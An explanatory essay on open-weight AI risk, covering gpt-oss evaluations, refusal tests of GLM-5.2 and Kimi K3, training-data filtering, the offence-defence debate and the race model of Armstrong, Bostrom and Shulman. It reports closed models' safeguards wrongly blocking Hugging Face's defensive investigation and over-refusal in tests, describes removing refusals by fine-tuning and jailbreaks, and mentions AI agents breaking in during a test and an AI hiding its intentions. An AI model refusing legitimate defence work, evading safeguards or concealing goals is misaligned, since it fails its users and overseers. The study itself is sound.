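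They compared the altered gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model that anyone could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model matched or nearly matched the unaltered gpt-oss.

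The hacking results were weaker. Extra training barely helped, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack in any of five simulated computer networks without hints. The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, mishandled its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon, problems that had little to do with security.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little biological capability but would not significantly advance what was possible, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. Some of their choices probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to other open models than it was. For instance, they did not give those models the same malicious training, so they underestimated what an attacker could already do with them. Other choices may have made gpt-oss look safer than it was. They used limited training data and simple tools,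 and did not try to teach the model the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

METR (2025), an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, checked the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine, including five of the six that METR considered most urgent. It only partly addressed the sixth, which was to publish clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI said it had set thresholds internally but did not share or explain them. Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss was roughly as capable as o3, but they can't check whether OpenAI set the High threshold sensibly. METR's nondisclosure agreement also gave OpenAI approval over its text, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

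The bigger difficulty is with marginal risk itself, because every release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. If ten developers, one after another, release a model that scores four points higher than the last on a test of dangerous skills, each can truthfully say it added little, but together they have added 40 points. Wallace and colleagues warned about this and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

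Hacking shows how far the baseline can move. A year after gpt-oss failed in every simulated network, British and American government testers tried Moonshot's open-weight model, Kimi K3, in a different simulated network. TechInformed reports that they judged it capable of attacking small, weakly defended company systems on its own, if someone directed it and gave it initial access. The networks are too different to measure the change, but it is hard to identify a release in between that a test of marginal risk alone would have stopped.

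### What GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 refuse

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and several groups soon tested it. AISI used a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 stalled around step 11. In later results reported by TechInformed, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and the leading American models averaged 28.5. The network had no defenders, so a well-protected company would be a harder target. Still, Semafor reported that open models' lag behind closed ones in hacking had shrunk from the 6 to 10 months AISI measured through most of 2025.

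The non-profit SaferAI tested whether models refuse potentially harmful tasks, as well as whether they can do them. According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks it was given in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

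The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got more varied results. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers and left the model's refusals in place.

| What CAISI gave the model | How GLM-5.2 responded |
|---|---|
| 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose | Refused most, even when CAISI added a published jailbreak |
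| 10 long tasks that involved building a working attack on a browser component | Never refused |
| Sensitive questions about biology | Answered more of them than the American models, but fewer than other Chinese models |

These results can be partly reconciled with SaferAI's. GLM-5.2 seems to recognise malicious wording better than dangerous tasks. In hacking, a dangerous request can easily contain no malicious wording, because a security engineer who wants to prove that a flaw is serious asks for much the same thing as a criminal who wants to exploit it. CAISI also tested only what people can get by asking the model. It describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, since anyone with the weights can remove the refusals.

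The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3's safeguards blocked neither the building of attacks nor offensive operations. The model was also much less capable than its closed rivals. In joint British and American tests, it did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target, in any of 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 on average. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* compares these results with a warning from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that open models with hacking skills near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and suggests that the alarm may be exaggerated. But Brockman was writing about models near the frontier, and Kimi K3 was well short of it. The results offer some reassurance about Kimi K3 but are weak evidence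 about a model released six months later.

Open-weight models don't have to be this compliant. Reflection, an American developer, released its first one, Beam, in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests. Its caution also affected harmless requests, of which it answered only 81.5%. Refusals like these may stop people who are careless, impulsive or unwilling to look for an altered copy, but they do much less against the attacker Wallace and colleagues had in mind.

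### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Training a model to refuse leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights, where further training can bring it out. A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on an ordinary collection of text and others on filtered versions of it.

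The filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for words associated with biological threats, such as "pathogen", and kept any document with fewer than two such words. More than 90% of the collection passed this stage. A small language model, trained on examples that experts had labelled, then classified the remaining documents as ones to keep or remove. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the word search had flagged, about 8% of the collection. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the main model.

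The filtered models had much less knowledge of the subject and did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. O'Brien and colleagues then trained them on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, but the models still resisted acquiring the missing knowledge after 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards, which developers added after the main training, usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of the best earlier methods.

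This is probably the most encouraging result for open weights, but O'Brien and colleagues are cautious about it. Ten thousand training steps took them about 17 hours on two specialised chips, and anyone who can do that can train for longer. They think an attacker would have more trouble finding good training material. Their dataset, a fairly harmless stand-in for truly dangerous knowledge, came from a project that cost more than $200,000. Their models were also small and not especially capable.

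The more serious weakness is that a model can use information it was never trained on. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a relevant passage, they answered questions about it well. An AI agent that can search the web may find such passages itself. Adding a second safeguard helped, but no combination withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text. Filtering therefore protects best where the dangerous information is hard to find elsewhere.

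Removing only some of the biology text from a model's training data may not make the model worse at biology. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology collections in gpt-oss's training data. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data had not been filtered this way, and found that the two did about equally well in biology. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filtering matter a great deal, but say that developers publish too little about their methods for anyone to compare them properly.

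Whether filtering training data works also depends on the kind of ability being removed. O'Brien and colleagues note that other researchers filtered out toxic language but didn't get models that reliably resisted bad behaviour. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small share of its documents. A general tendency, such as going along with a harmful request, doesn't depend on particular facts, so the model can learn it from almost any document.

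Hacking falls between the two. It requires some specialist knowledge, but much of it is programming, patience and working out how a system behaves, and customers want the same skills in a model that writes software. Casper and colleagues list hacking and cyber defence as skills that may be too closely connected for filtering to separate. The failures of gpt-oss also suggest this. If it failed because it lacked general competence, then making a model better at ordinary work will also make it a better hacker, whether or not its training included hacking material.

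Moonshot has since provided a test case by taking cyberattack material out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as the first section mentioned. The previous model scored 33%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The score therefore rose by 48 points between models, when it would have risen by 57.5 without the filtering, so the filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement.

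The restriction had an effect: the released model failed on 19% of the problems, twice the unrestricted model's 9.5%, and the additional failures may well have been on the hardest problems. But this effect was small compared with the progress from improving the model overall. The released model's 81% success rate was also measured before any attempt to train the missing skills back in. An attacker would find suitable training material more easily than in biology, because security researchers publish so much of it.

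### Whether open weights help attackers or defenders more

Defenders can download the same models as attackers, and supporters of open weights believe that defenders will often gain more from them. This is a claim about the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a widely available capability helps attackers or defenders more.

Supporters made the case in an open letter dated 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), at a time when some American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. The first 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, Hugging Face and the security company CrowdStrike. By 2 August there were 235, according to Willison (2026), and OpenAI had joined them. They conceded that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. Their argument was that:

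1. Attackers will use advanced AI whatever the law says about open weights.
2. Defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and answer those attacks.
3. Relying on a few closed models leaves everyone exposed if one of those models fails, or if someone breaches it.
4. So widely available open models make society safer.

Nvidia claimed in a blog post that defenders who can't run advanced AI on their own systems lose the ability to respond "at exactly the moment speed matters most", as quoted in Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

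Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a few days later in a statement that Anthropic published. He said his company had never wanted to ban open weights, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also agreed with the letter that they help competition and give customers more control. But he thought it at least as likely that broad access would help attackers more, giving biology as an example. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials. Developing, making and distributing a defence would take years even if it went well, as it did with the Covid-19 vaccines. He wanted developers to test every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for such dangers before release, instead of assuming an answer.

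Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Nvidia sells the chips used to run open ones. That doesn't settle who is right, and they are partly talking about different things. Nearly all the letter's examples of defence come from computer security, where defenders have a big advantage that doctors lack. Once somebody finds a flaw in a program, its maker can send one correction to every user. If AI finds flaws faster than programmers create new ones, software could eventually become harder to attack.

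Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told reporters that a hospital can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week. The hospital's software vendor may have a fix ready the next day, but the hospital must still install it without disrupting its work. A newly released model therefore gives attackers an advantage that may last for months, and someone may release a better model before defenders catch up. AISI sees the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, provided they can use the best closed models during it.

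In July 2026, Hugging Face's staff wanted to use AI to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents, which had happened during a test. According to CBS News, the safeguards on advanced closed models such as Claude Opus and Fable wrongly flagged this work as an attempted attack and blocked it. Hugging Face turned to open-weight models, including GLM-5.2. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more, a claim Papadatos called overstated.

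The case supports the letter's second premise. Hugging Face urgently needed help defending itself, the closed models refused, and an open model, GLM-5.2, helped. The case also shows that strict refusals can hinder defenders, which tests like SaferAI's don't measure because they count every refusal as a success. GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it didn't refuse, and that same lack of refusals was what worried SaferAI.

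The case supports the rest of the argument less well. Hugging Face used the model to investigate a break-in after it happened, which is easier than preventing one. It is also a technology company whose business is running AI models, so its experience is weak evidence of what a hospital or a town council could do. A closed developer could have solved the problem by giving a known victim a version with fewer restrictions, much as Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to selected partners. Open weights, though, offered help that didn't depend on a company's permission, which matters a lot in an emergency. The attackers' agents ran on closed models from OpenAI, so we can't learn from this case what happens when attackers have open ones.

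It also provides no evidence about biology, where Amodei's argument looks stronger. The human body can't be updated like software, and a laboratory with a copy of GLM-5.2 still has to run trials and build factories. Fortunately, filtering seems to work best in biology. A developer could remove the most dangerous biology from a model and leave in most of the computer security, where defenders have more to gain. The model could still read any dangerous passage that a user found and gave to it.

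### The number of people who can act

Nick Bostrom has made a more general argument that doesn't depend on a particular technology. The more people who can each cause a disaster without anyone else's agreement, the likelier it is that one of them will. If each of *n* people has a small, independent chance *p* of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose *p* is one in 100,000. The yearly risk is then about 0.01% with ten such people and 63% with 100,000, even though each individual is no more dangerous.

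Developers can release a dangerous model without meaning any harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of well-meaning people who each judge separately whether to take an irreversible step. If any one of them can take it alone, the most optimistic member effectively decides for the group, and the larger the group, the more likely that member is to be wrong. Releasing weights is a step of this kind. If five developers have equally dangerous models and each has an independent 10% chance of mistakenly judging its own safe to release, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them releases its model.

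The argument depends on what *n* counts. Hundreds of millions of people use closed models, but safeguards restrict their access to the dangerous abilities, so *n* is the number who can get past those safeguards. With open weights, *n* is limited by skill, equipment and the other things a disaster requires, such as a laboratory. For most crimes today, these limits probably matter more than access to a model, but they matter less as models take over more of the work.

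The formula also leaves out defenders, whose number grows with access too. Wider access may be safer when one defender's success protects everybody, as when someone reports a flaw and the software maker fixes it. But it is more dangerous when a single attacker can harm everybody and no defender can undo the damage. Bostrom's argument is therefore most troubling in this second kind of case, as is Amodei's.

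### Waiting for a first small disaster

If the balance is so uncertain, governments could wait and see. Scott Alexander, who criticised OpenAI's plans in 2015, now takes roughly this view. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, he says he is neutral about open weights but doubts that they can last. His earlier objection assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, so that anyone with a copy could become a leading developer. In fact, progress takes enormous computing power, and people who download a model can use it but not improve on it much.

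His argument for waiting is political. People hate making sacrifices to prevent a disaster that hasn't happened, but they react strongly, even excessively, once one has. Campaigning for early action therefore takes a lot of effort and usually fails, so he would save it for dangers where the first warning would come too late. He includes takeover by a superintelligent AI, because such an AI would hide its intentions until it was sure to win.

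He thinks misuse of open weights is different. If criminals use open models for hacking, the damage may run to billions of dollars, and governments will ban the models long before the internet collapses. Bioterrorism scares him more, but most bioterrorists have been bad at it. The median death toll in Wikipedia's list of non-state incidents is zero. AI would make such attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, so the first success would probably kill a few people and lead to a ban. Until then, the public would keep the benefits of open weights, which he takes seriously. He fears a future in which a few companies set the terms on which people can use AI.

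Alexander thinks the strongest objection to his own argument is that the first warning may be a catastrophe. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that nobody may attempt an attack during the short period when AI has made attacks somewhat more effective but not yet catastrophic. He answers that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking alone should be enough to alarm governments.

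Some invented numbers show how much depends on the first part of that answer. Suppose somebody makes a serious attempt once every four years on average, and the dangerous period lasts two years. The chance that it passes without an attempt is about 61%. If AI raises the rate to one attempt a year, the chance falls to about 14%. The lower rate is much safer, but it still leaves about a 39% chance of at least one attempt, which is high when an attempt could be catastrophic. The second part assumes that a government frightened by hacking would also restrict models that are dangerous in biology. That seems plausible if it bans open weights altogether, but less so if it only tightens the rules on computer security.

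A ban would also come too late for every model already released. This matters less if progress is gradual, since the models in circulation would be about as dangerous as the one that caused the first, bearable disaster. In experiments on gpt-oss, most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding a web browser, even with OpenAI's own training methods, which suggests that attackers can't push an old model very far beyond its original abilities. But a single government can stop only its own developers, and in 2026 the most capable open-weight models were coming from China. Amodei thought Beijing might cooperate against biological weapons, because they threaten China as well.

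Governments must also recognise the first disaster when it comes. People have already used open-weight models to do serious harm, and no ban has followed. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse, and they cite language models fine-tuned for malicious tasks. The record on hacking and biology is harder to interpret, because misuse of closed models is much easier to detect. Anthropic could report the people who misused Claude because it had their accounts. If someone misuses a downloaded model in the same way, investigators may find the computer it ran on, or they may never learn that the attacker used AI.

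## How openness affects competition and the time left for safety

Criminals are not the only people who learn from what a developer publishes. Rival developers learn from it too, and this can make even a careful developer more dangerous, because a company with competitors close behind has less time to spend on safety. Bostrom gave this effect more weight than the worry that openness speeds up AI progress in general. He reasoned roughly as follows:

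1. Developers differ in their methods, computing power and data. If they all have the same methods, only computing power and data can keep one of them ahead.
2. More developers will therefore be near the front when somebody builds the first superintelligent AI, and the leader will have only a short lead.
3. Some safety work may have to wait until the rest of the system exists, and some safeguards may make the system slower or weaker.
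4. A developer with a short lead can't stop for that work, or accept a weaker system, without losing the lead to somebody less careful.
5. So openness makes loss of control more likely.

Bostrom gives the example of a control method that takes six months to design, install and test once the rest of the system works. A developer with a two-year lead can do this work and still finish well ahead. If the lead is two months, rivals will have an equally capable system, without the controls, for the last four months of the work. If there are many rivals, at least one will probably go ahead without adequate safeguards, and getting everyone to agree to wait is harder.

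Developers could lose the other option, accepting a safer but weaker system, for longer. Bostrom imagined a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer far enough ahead could use the slower AI for a while, until someone finds a method of control that slows it less or governments agree to keep the faster, more dangerous version off the market. A developer in a close race would lose to a competitor with the faster version. Hugging Face faced a milder form of this problem after its break-in. When Claude's safeguards blocked its investigation, it switched to GLM-5.2, which had fewer. However, Moonshot accepted a lower hacking score for Kimi K3.1 Pro while competing with much richer companies, so some sacrifices are possible even in a close race.

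### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this worry into a simple mathematical model. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is drawn at random from between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0, no precautions at all, and 1, complete safety. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down.

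The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The other teams' precautions make no difference. Each team values the possible outcomes like this:

- 1 if it wins and its AI works safely
- 0 if the winning AI causes a disaster, whoever built it
- 1 − *e* if a rival wins and the rival's AI works safely

A team's enmity, *e*, is 0 if it doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

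Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know about each other.

| What each team knows | Level of safety in equilibrium (never above 1) |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | μ ÷ (*e* × *n*) for every team |
| Only its own capability, *c* | *c* ÷ (*e* × *n* − *e* + 1) for each team |
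| Every team's capability | For the winner, its lead in capability ÷ *e* |

The formula in the top row comes from comparing the gain and loss from a small cut in safety. If a team that knows nothing lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is *s* × *e* × ε ÷ μ. But the team already had a 1 in *n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut only makes its own AI more dangerous, for an expected loss of ε ÷ *n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*).

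In an example where two teams know each other's capabilities, Team A has a capability of 0.8 and Team B has 0.5, so A leads by 0.3. Enmity is 0.6. According to the formula, A chooses a safety level of 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

A would like to be more careful, but B would then overtake it. To beat A, B must cut its own safety to just below 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, which would make winning worth about 0.2 to it. If B lets A win, it gets 0.5 × (1 − 0.6), which is also 0.2, so B has nothing to gain by cutting. Now suppose A raises its safety to 0.6. B could then win with a safety level just under 0.3. Winning would be worth almost 0.3 to B, more than the 0.24 it would get by letting A win. B would therefore take the risk, and the resulting AI would be less safe than if A had kept its safety at 0.5.

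If shared methods halve A's lead to 0.15, A's safety falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises to 75%. With a lead of 0.6, A could take every precaution.

More teams make the lead shorter. When chance sets the capabilities, the average distance between the best two teams is μ ÷ (*n* + 1), which is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. When teams don't know their capabilities, extra rivals do harm in a different way: each team is less likely to win with its present precautions, so it risks less by cutting them. The formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and μ is 2:

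| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that knowledge of capabilities also raises the danger. When two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, they have little reason to reduce safety, because capability varies so widely that a small reduction will seldom decide the race. When they can see each other's capabilities, they sometimes find that they are nearly level, and then a small reduction does decide it. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it finds that it is weak.

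There are exceptions. When enmity is 0.5, μ is 4 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 4.0% with five teams and 4.7% with two, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak. Knowing everyone's capability can also be safer than knowing only one's own. When enmity and μ are both 0.5, two teams have a 67% chance of disaster if they know both capabilities and 78% if each knows only its own. It is still safest for teams to know no one's capability, including their own.

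### How far the model applies to openness

The model has no variable for openness, but openness could affect several of its variables at once. Publishing methods makes teams more alike, which shortens the lead, and it may let more teams compete. Both usually raise the danger. But Armstrong and colleagues also listed "sharing technologies or discoveries" among the ways to build trust and reduce enmity. In the example above, if sharing halved both the lead and the enmity, A's safety would stay at 0.5. The model supports Bostrom's argument only if openness shortens leads by a larger proportion than it reduces enmity.

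The model also assumes that the race ends with the first powerful AI. If progress is gradual, a developer that falls behind can retake the lead within months, so it has less reason to gamble on winning now. But the danger also continues after a careful developer wins, because less careful ones can later build or download something equally capable. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models … Don't Include Open Source AI* criticizes several well-known forecasts of how powerful AI might arrive for overlooking this. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the leading companies are terrified of losing control of their newest systems, but there is no mention of the open models that would have the same abilities a year later.

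Someone who helped write the scenario replied in the discussion below the essay that a year is so long when progress is very fast that the open models would hardly matter. By then, an "army of superintelligences" could find a terrorist group using one, or limit the damage. He said he wasn't confident about this. His argument depends on takeoff being fast and the leader's own systems being safe and willing to help. In a slow takeoff, the safety of the second, fifth and twentieth developers matters as well as the winner's.

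The assumption that precautions only slow a team down is also open to question. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company's safety practices help it recruit and so give its rivals a reason to adopt them. Amodei asks new staff to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he reports that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. This evidence comes from his own experience of recruiting, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. But there is at least one public example. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, and Sam Altman soon announced that OpenAI would do it too. Amodei also admits that a company has more influence over others when it is in the lead, but that its lead speeds up the whole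 field.

The finding about knowledge applies to a decision OpenAI made in November 2026, when it published years of internal measurements of how well its models predict text after pre-training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who conceded that the figures give competitors a clearer idea of where OpenAI stands. In the model behind the finding, that knowledge makes things worse. Pachocki thought the need for shared safety measures was more important, and he hoped the measurements would help developers agree on limits.

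The model leaves out such agreements, although Armstrong and colleagues mention that coordination could move teams away from a dangerous equilibrium. To check that a rival is keeping to a limit, developers need to know roughly what it has built. Disclosing capabilities therefore looks harmful if the race continues, but helpful if it makes an agreement possible. In either case, OpenAI could publish its measurements without publishing the methods behind them.

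### Promises to share the benefits

Bostrom described one way openness could reduce the pressure to hurry. If developers and their backers expect to share fully in the benefits of AI even when someone else builds it first, they have less motive to put speed before safety, and they should find it easier to cooperate. Openness today might make this expectation credible by creating a custom of sharing or by committing developers in ways they can't easily reverse later.

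In the race model, such a promise lowers enmity, and the effect can be large. If it cut enmity from 0.6 to 0.3 in the two-team example, Team A could take every precaution with the same lead of 0.3, because Team B would rather share in A's success than win with a dangerous system of its own.

Sharing the benefits of AI doesn't require sharing the methods. A developer could promise its rivals part of its profits, or promise everyone cheap access to the medicines its AI discovers, and still keep its weights and training techniques private. That would reduce hostility without shortening the developer's lead. Openness about methods helps only if it makes people more likely to believe the promise.

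Releasing one model openly has not committed developers to releasing the next. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), a Japanese report on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, describes how developers' policies have shifted. OpenAI released GPT-2 openly, kept GPT-3 closed and then returned to open weights with gpt-oss. Meta went from the open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark. Moonshot attached stricter conditions to Kimi K3 than to Kimi K2.

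Money may also be the wrong thing to promise. A company's investors might accept a share of a rival's profits, but a government that fears another country's army would want more. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that after Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, Donald Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins" and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Neither answer suggests that enmity between the two governments is low, or that a company could do much to lower it.

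### Whether secrecy would slow the race

A different reply to Bostrom is that developers may race just as hard without openness. Closed developers still know they have rivals, and they may overestimate those rivals' progress if they can't see it.

The current leaders are good evidence for this, because they are closed and yet their models score almost the same. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of general ability. Between February and April 2026, four closed developers released models that scored between 155 and 157 on it: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Meta's Muse Spark. OpenAI then moved slightly ahead with GPT-5.5, which scored 158. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. The best open-weight model at the time, Kimi K2.6, scored about 152.

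A developer that wants to pause has to worry about its nearest rival, whether that rival is open or closed. In spring 2026, a leader that stopped for six months would probably have lost its place to another closed company before an open-weight model caught up. Withholding weights had not given any closed company a comfortable lead. Bostrom noted in 2016 that ideas also spread when staff and interns move between companies, which no licence prevents.

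This doesn't show that openness is harmless, because if the four companies had published all their methods, the differences between them might have been smaller still, and more developers might have joined them. How many could have joined depends on how many had enough chips. Bostrom argues that developers with the same methods will still differ in computing power, and today that difference is enormous. The more a leader's advantage comes from its chips, the less of that advantage it gives up by publishing its methods.

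The software engineer Jake Gold (2026) argues in *An open letter to Dario* that compulsory openness would slow the race. He wants a law requiring companies to release the weights of any model on the day they offer it to the public. Bostrom's discussion of innovation gives this argument some support. Companies pay for research partly because they can profit from ideas that nobody else has, so a rule that removed this advantage could reduce their spending. They would still have some reason to invest, because copying takes time and a company can give away its software and sell something that goes with it, such as technical support. Bostrom thought the overall effect of such a rule on progress was unclear. He thought a single developer that chose to share more was more likely to speed progress up, since everyone else could still profit from secrets.

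Gold's law would not cover models that companies use only internally, so a developer could keep its best system to itself and use it to build the next one. Outsiders would then see less of the race than they do now. For the models it did cover, the law would make every dangerous release permanent and remove the leader's advantage on release day. Developers might move more slowly, but none could spend six months on safety work on a released system before its rivals had it.

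### How far open-weight models are behind

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026) gives the newest estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. For each major open-weight release, Raschka measured the time from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights became public. The scores come from the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, which puts old and new models on one scale.

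Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot released the weights. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December. The lags for older releases fall in the same range, at 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 95 days for Kimi K3 and 130 days for DeepSeek R1.

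These figures are for the gap at its smallest, since it grows every day until the next release. By 3 December, the gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro had widened from 64 days to 93, although neither model had changed. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

Other estimates are mostly similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists several. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reports another from the non-profit Mozilla, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

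| Estimate | Date | What it measures | Open-weight models behind by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | August 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
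| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability, best open-weight model | 3 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability, best American open-weight model | 6 months |

The gap between open and closed models narrowed until early 2025 but has since widened. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports that, on a set of common tests compared by Mozilla, closed models led by 8 percentage points in January 2024, by half a point that August and by almost nothing when DeepSeek R1 appeared in early 2025. By July 2026 their lead was 3.3 points. The gap may widen further because American rules have made it harder for Chinese developers to rent advanced chips abroad and closed developers are doing more to prevent distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November 2026 that the gap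 could reach nine months.

### Why the real gap may be different

Test scores can make open-weight models look closer to the leading models than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). Open models trailed by about four to six months on the nine benchmarks with public questions, and by eight to ten months on the eight with private questions. One likely explanation is that developers of open models train more heavily, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public questions. But the private tests may also happen to measure skills at which open models are weaker.

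The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the choice of tests. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published when it announced the model, and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). @IT reports that it came third on a well-known programming test but only tenth on an index of more practical work by AI agents. Mozilla found the same pattern across open models, which were close to closed ones in coding and general knowledge but further behind in reasoning, long documents and complicated multi-step tasks. The skills where they lag probably matter most for building better AI, so they may also matter most for the race.

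A fixed set of tests eventually becomes too easy to separate the best models, and a new set can suddenly change the measured gap between them. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that the best open-weight model was three points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis' main index. In November, after Artificial Analysis had changed some of the tests and Anthropic had released Fable 5.2, the best open-weight model scored 47 and the leader 65. Raschka avoided that index for this reason.

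All these comparisons leave out models that only their developers can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached a given score earlier with a private model. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's measurements show a further improvement from GPT-6.2 to its next internal model. If closed developers use their unreleased models for research, their real lead is longer than the public scores show.

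The gap is wider for people without the hardware to run the largest open models. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's setup for running it lists at least 64 specialised chips. On Mozilla's chart, the best open model that fits on one server is 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip is 23 points below. Most individuals are therefore more than four months behind. Rival developers already have the chips, so the four-month gap applies to them.

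A lag in months can also hide a growing difference in ability. Epoch AI's estimate rose from 3 months and about 7 points on its index to 4 months and 8 points. If AI starts to speed up AI research, as Amodei believes it has, a developer three months behind may have a much larger gap in ability to close than it did in 2025. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could also pull ahead by continuously training their models on feedback from users. Open developers get little of that feedback when people run the models on their own computers.

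### What the present lead would buy

All of these estimates leave little room for one company to pause for long. If the developer of the best closed model stopped for Bostrom's six months while open developers, two to six months behind, kept up their recent pace, an open-weight model as capable as the leader's would probably appear before the pause ended. A closed rival would probably catch up with the leader sooner.

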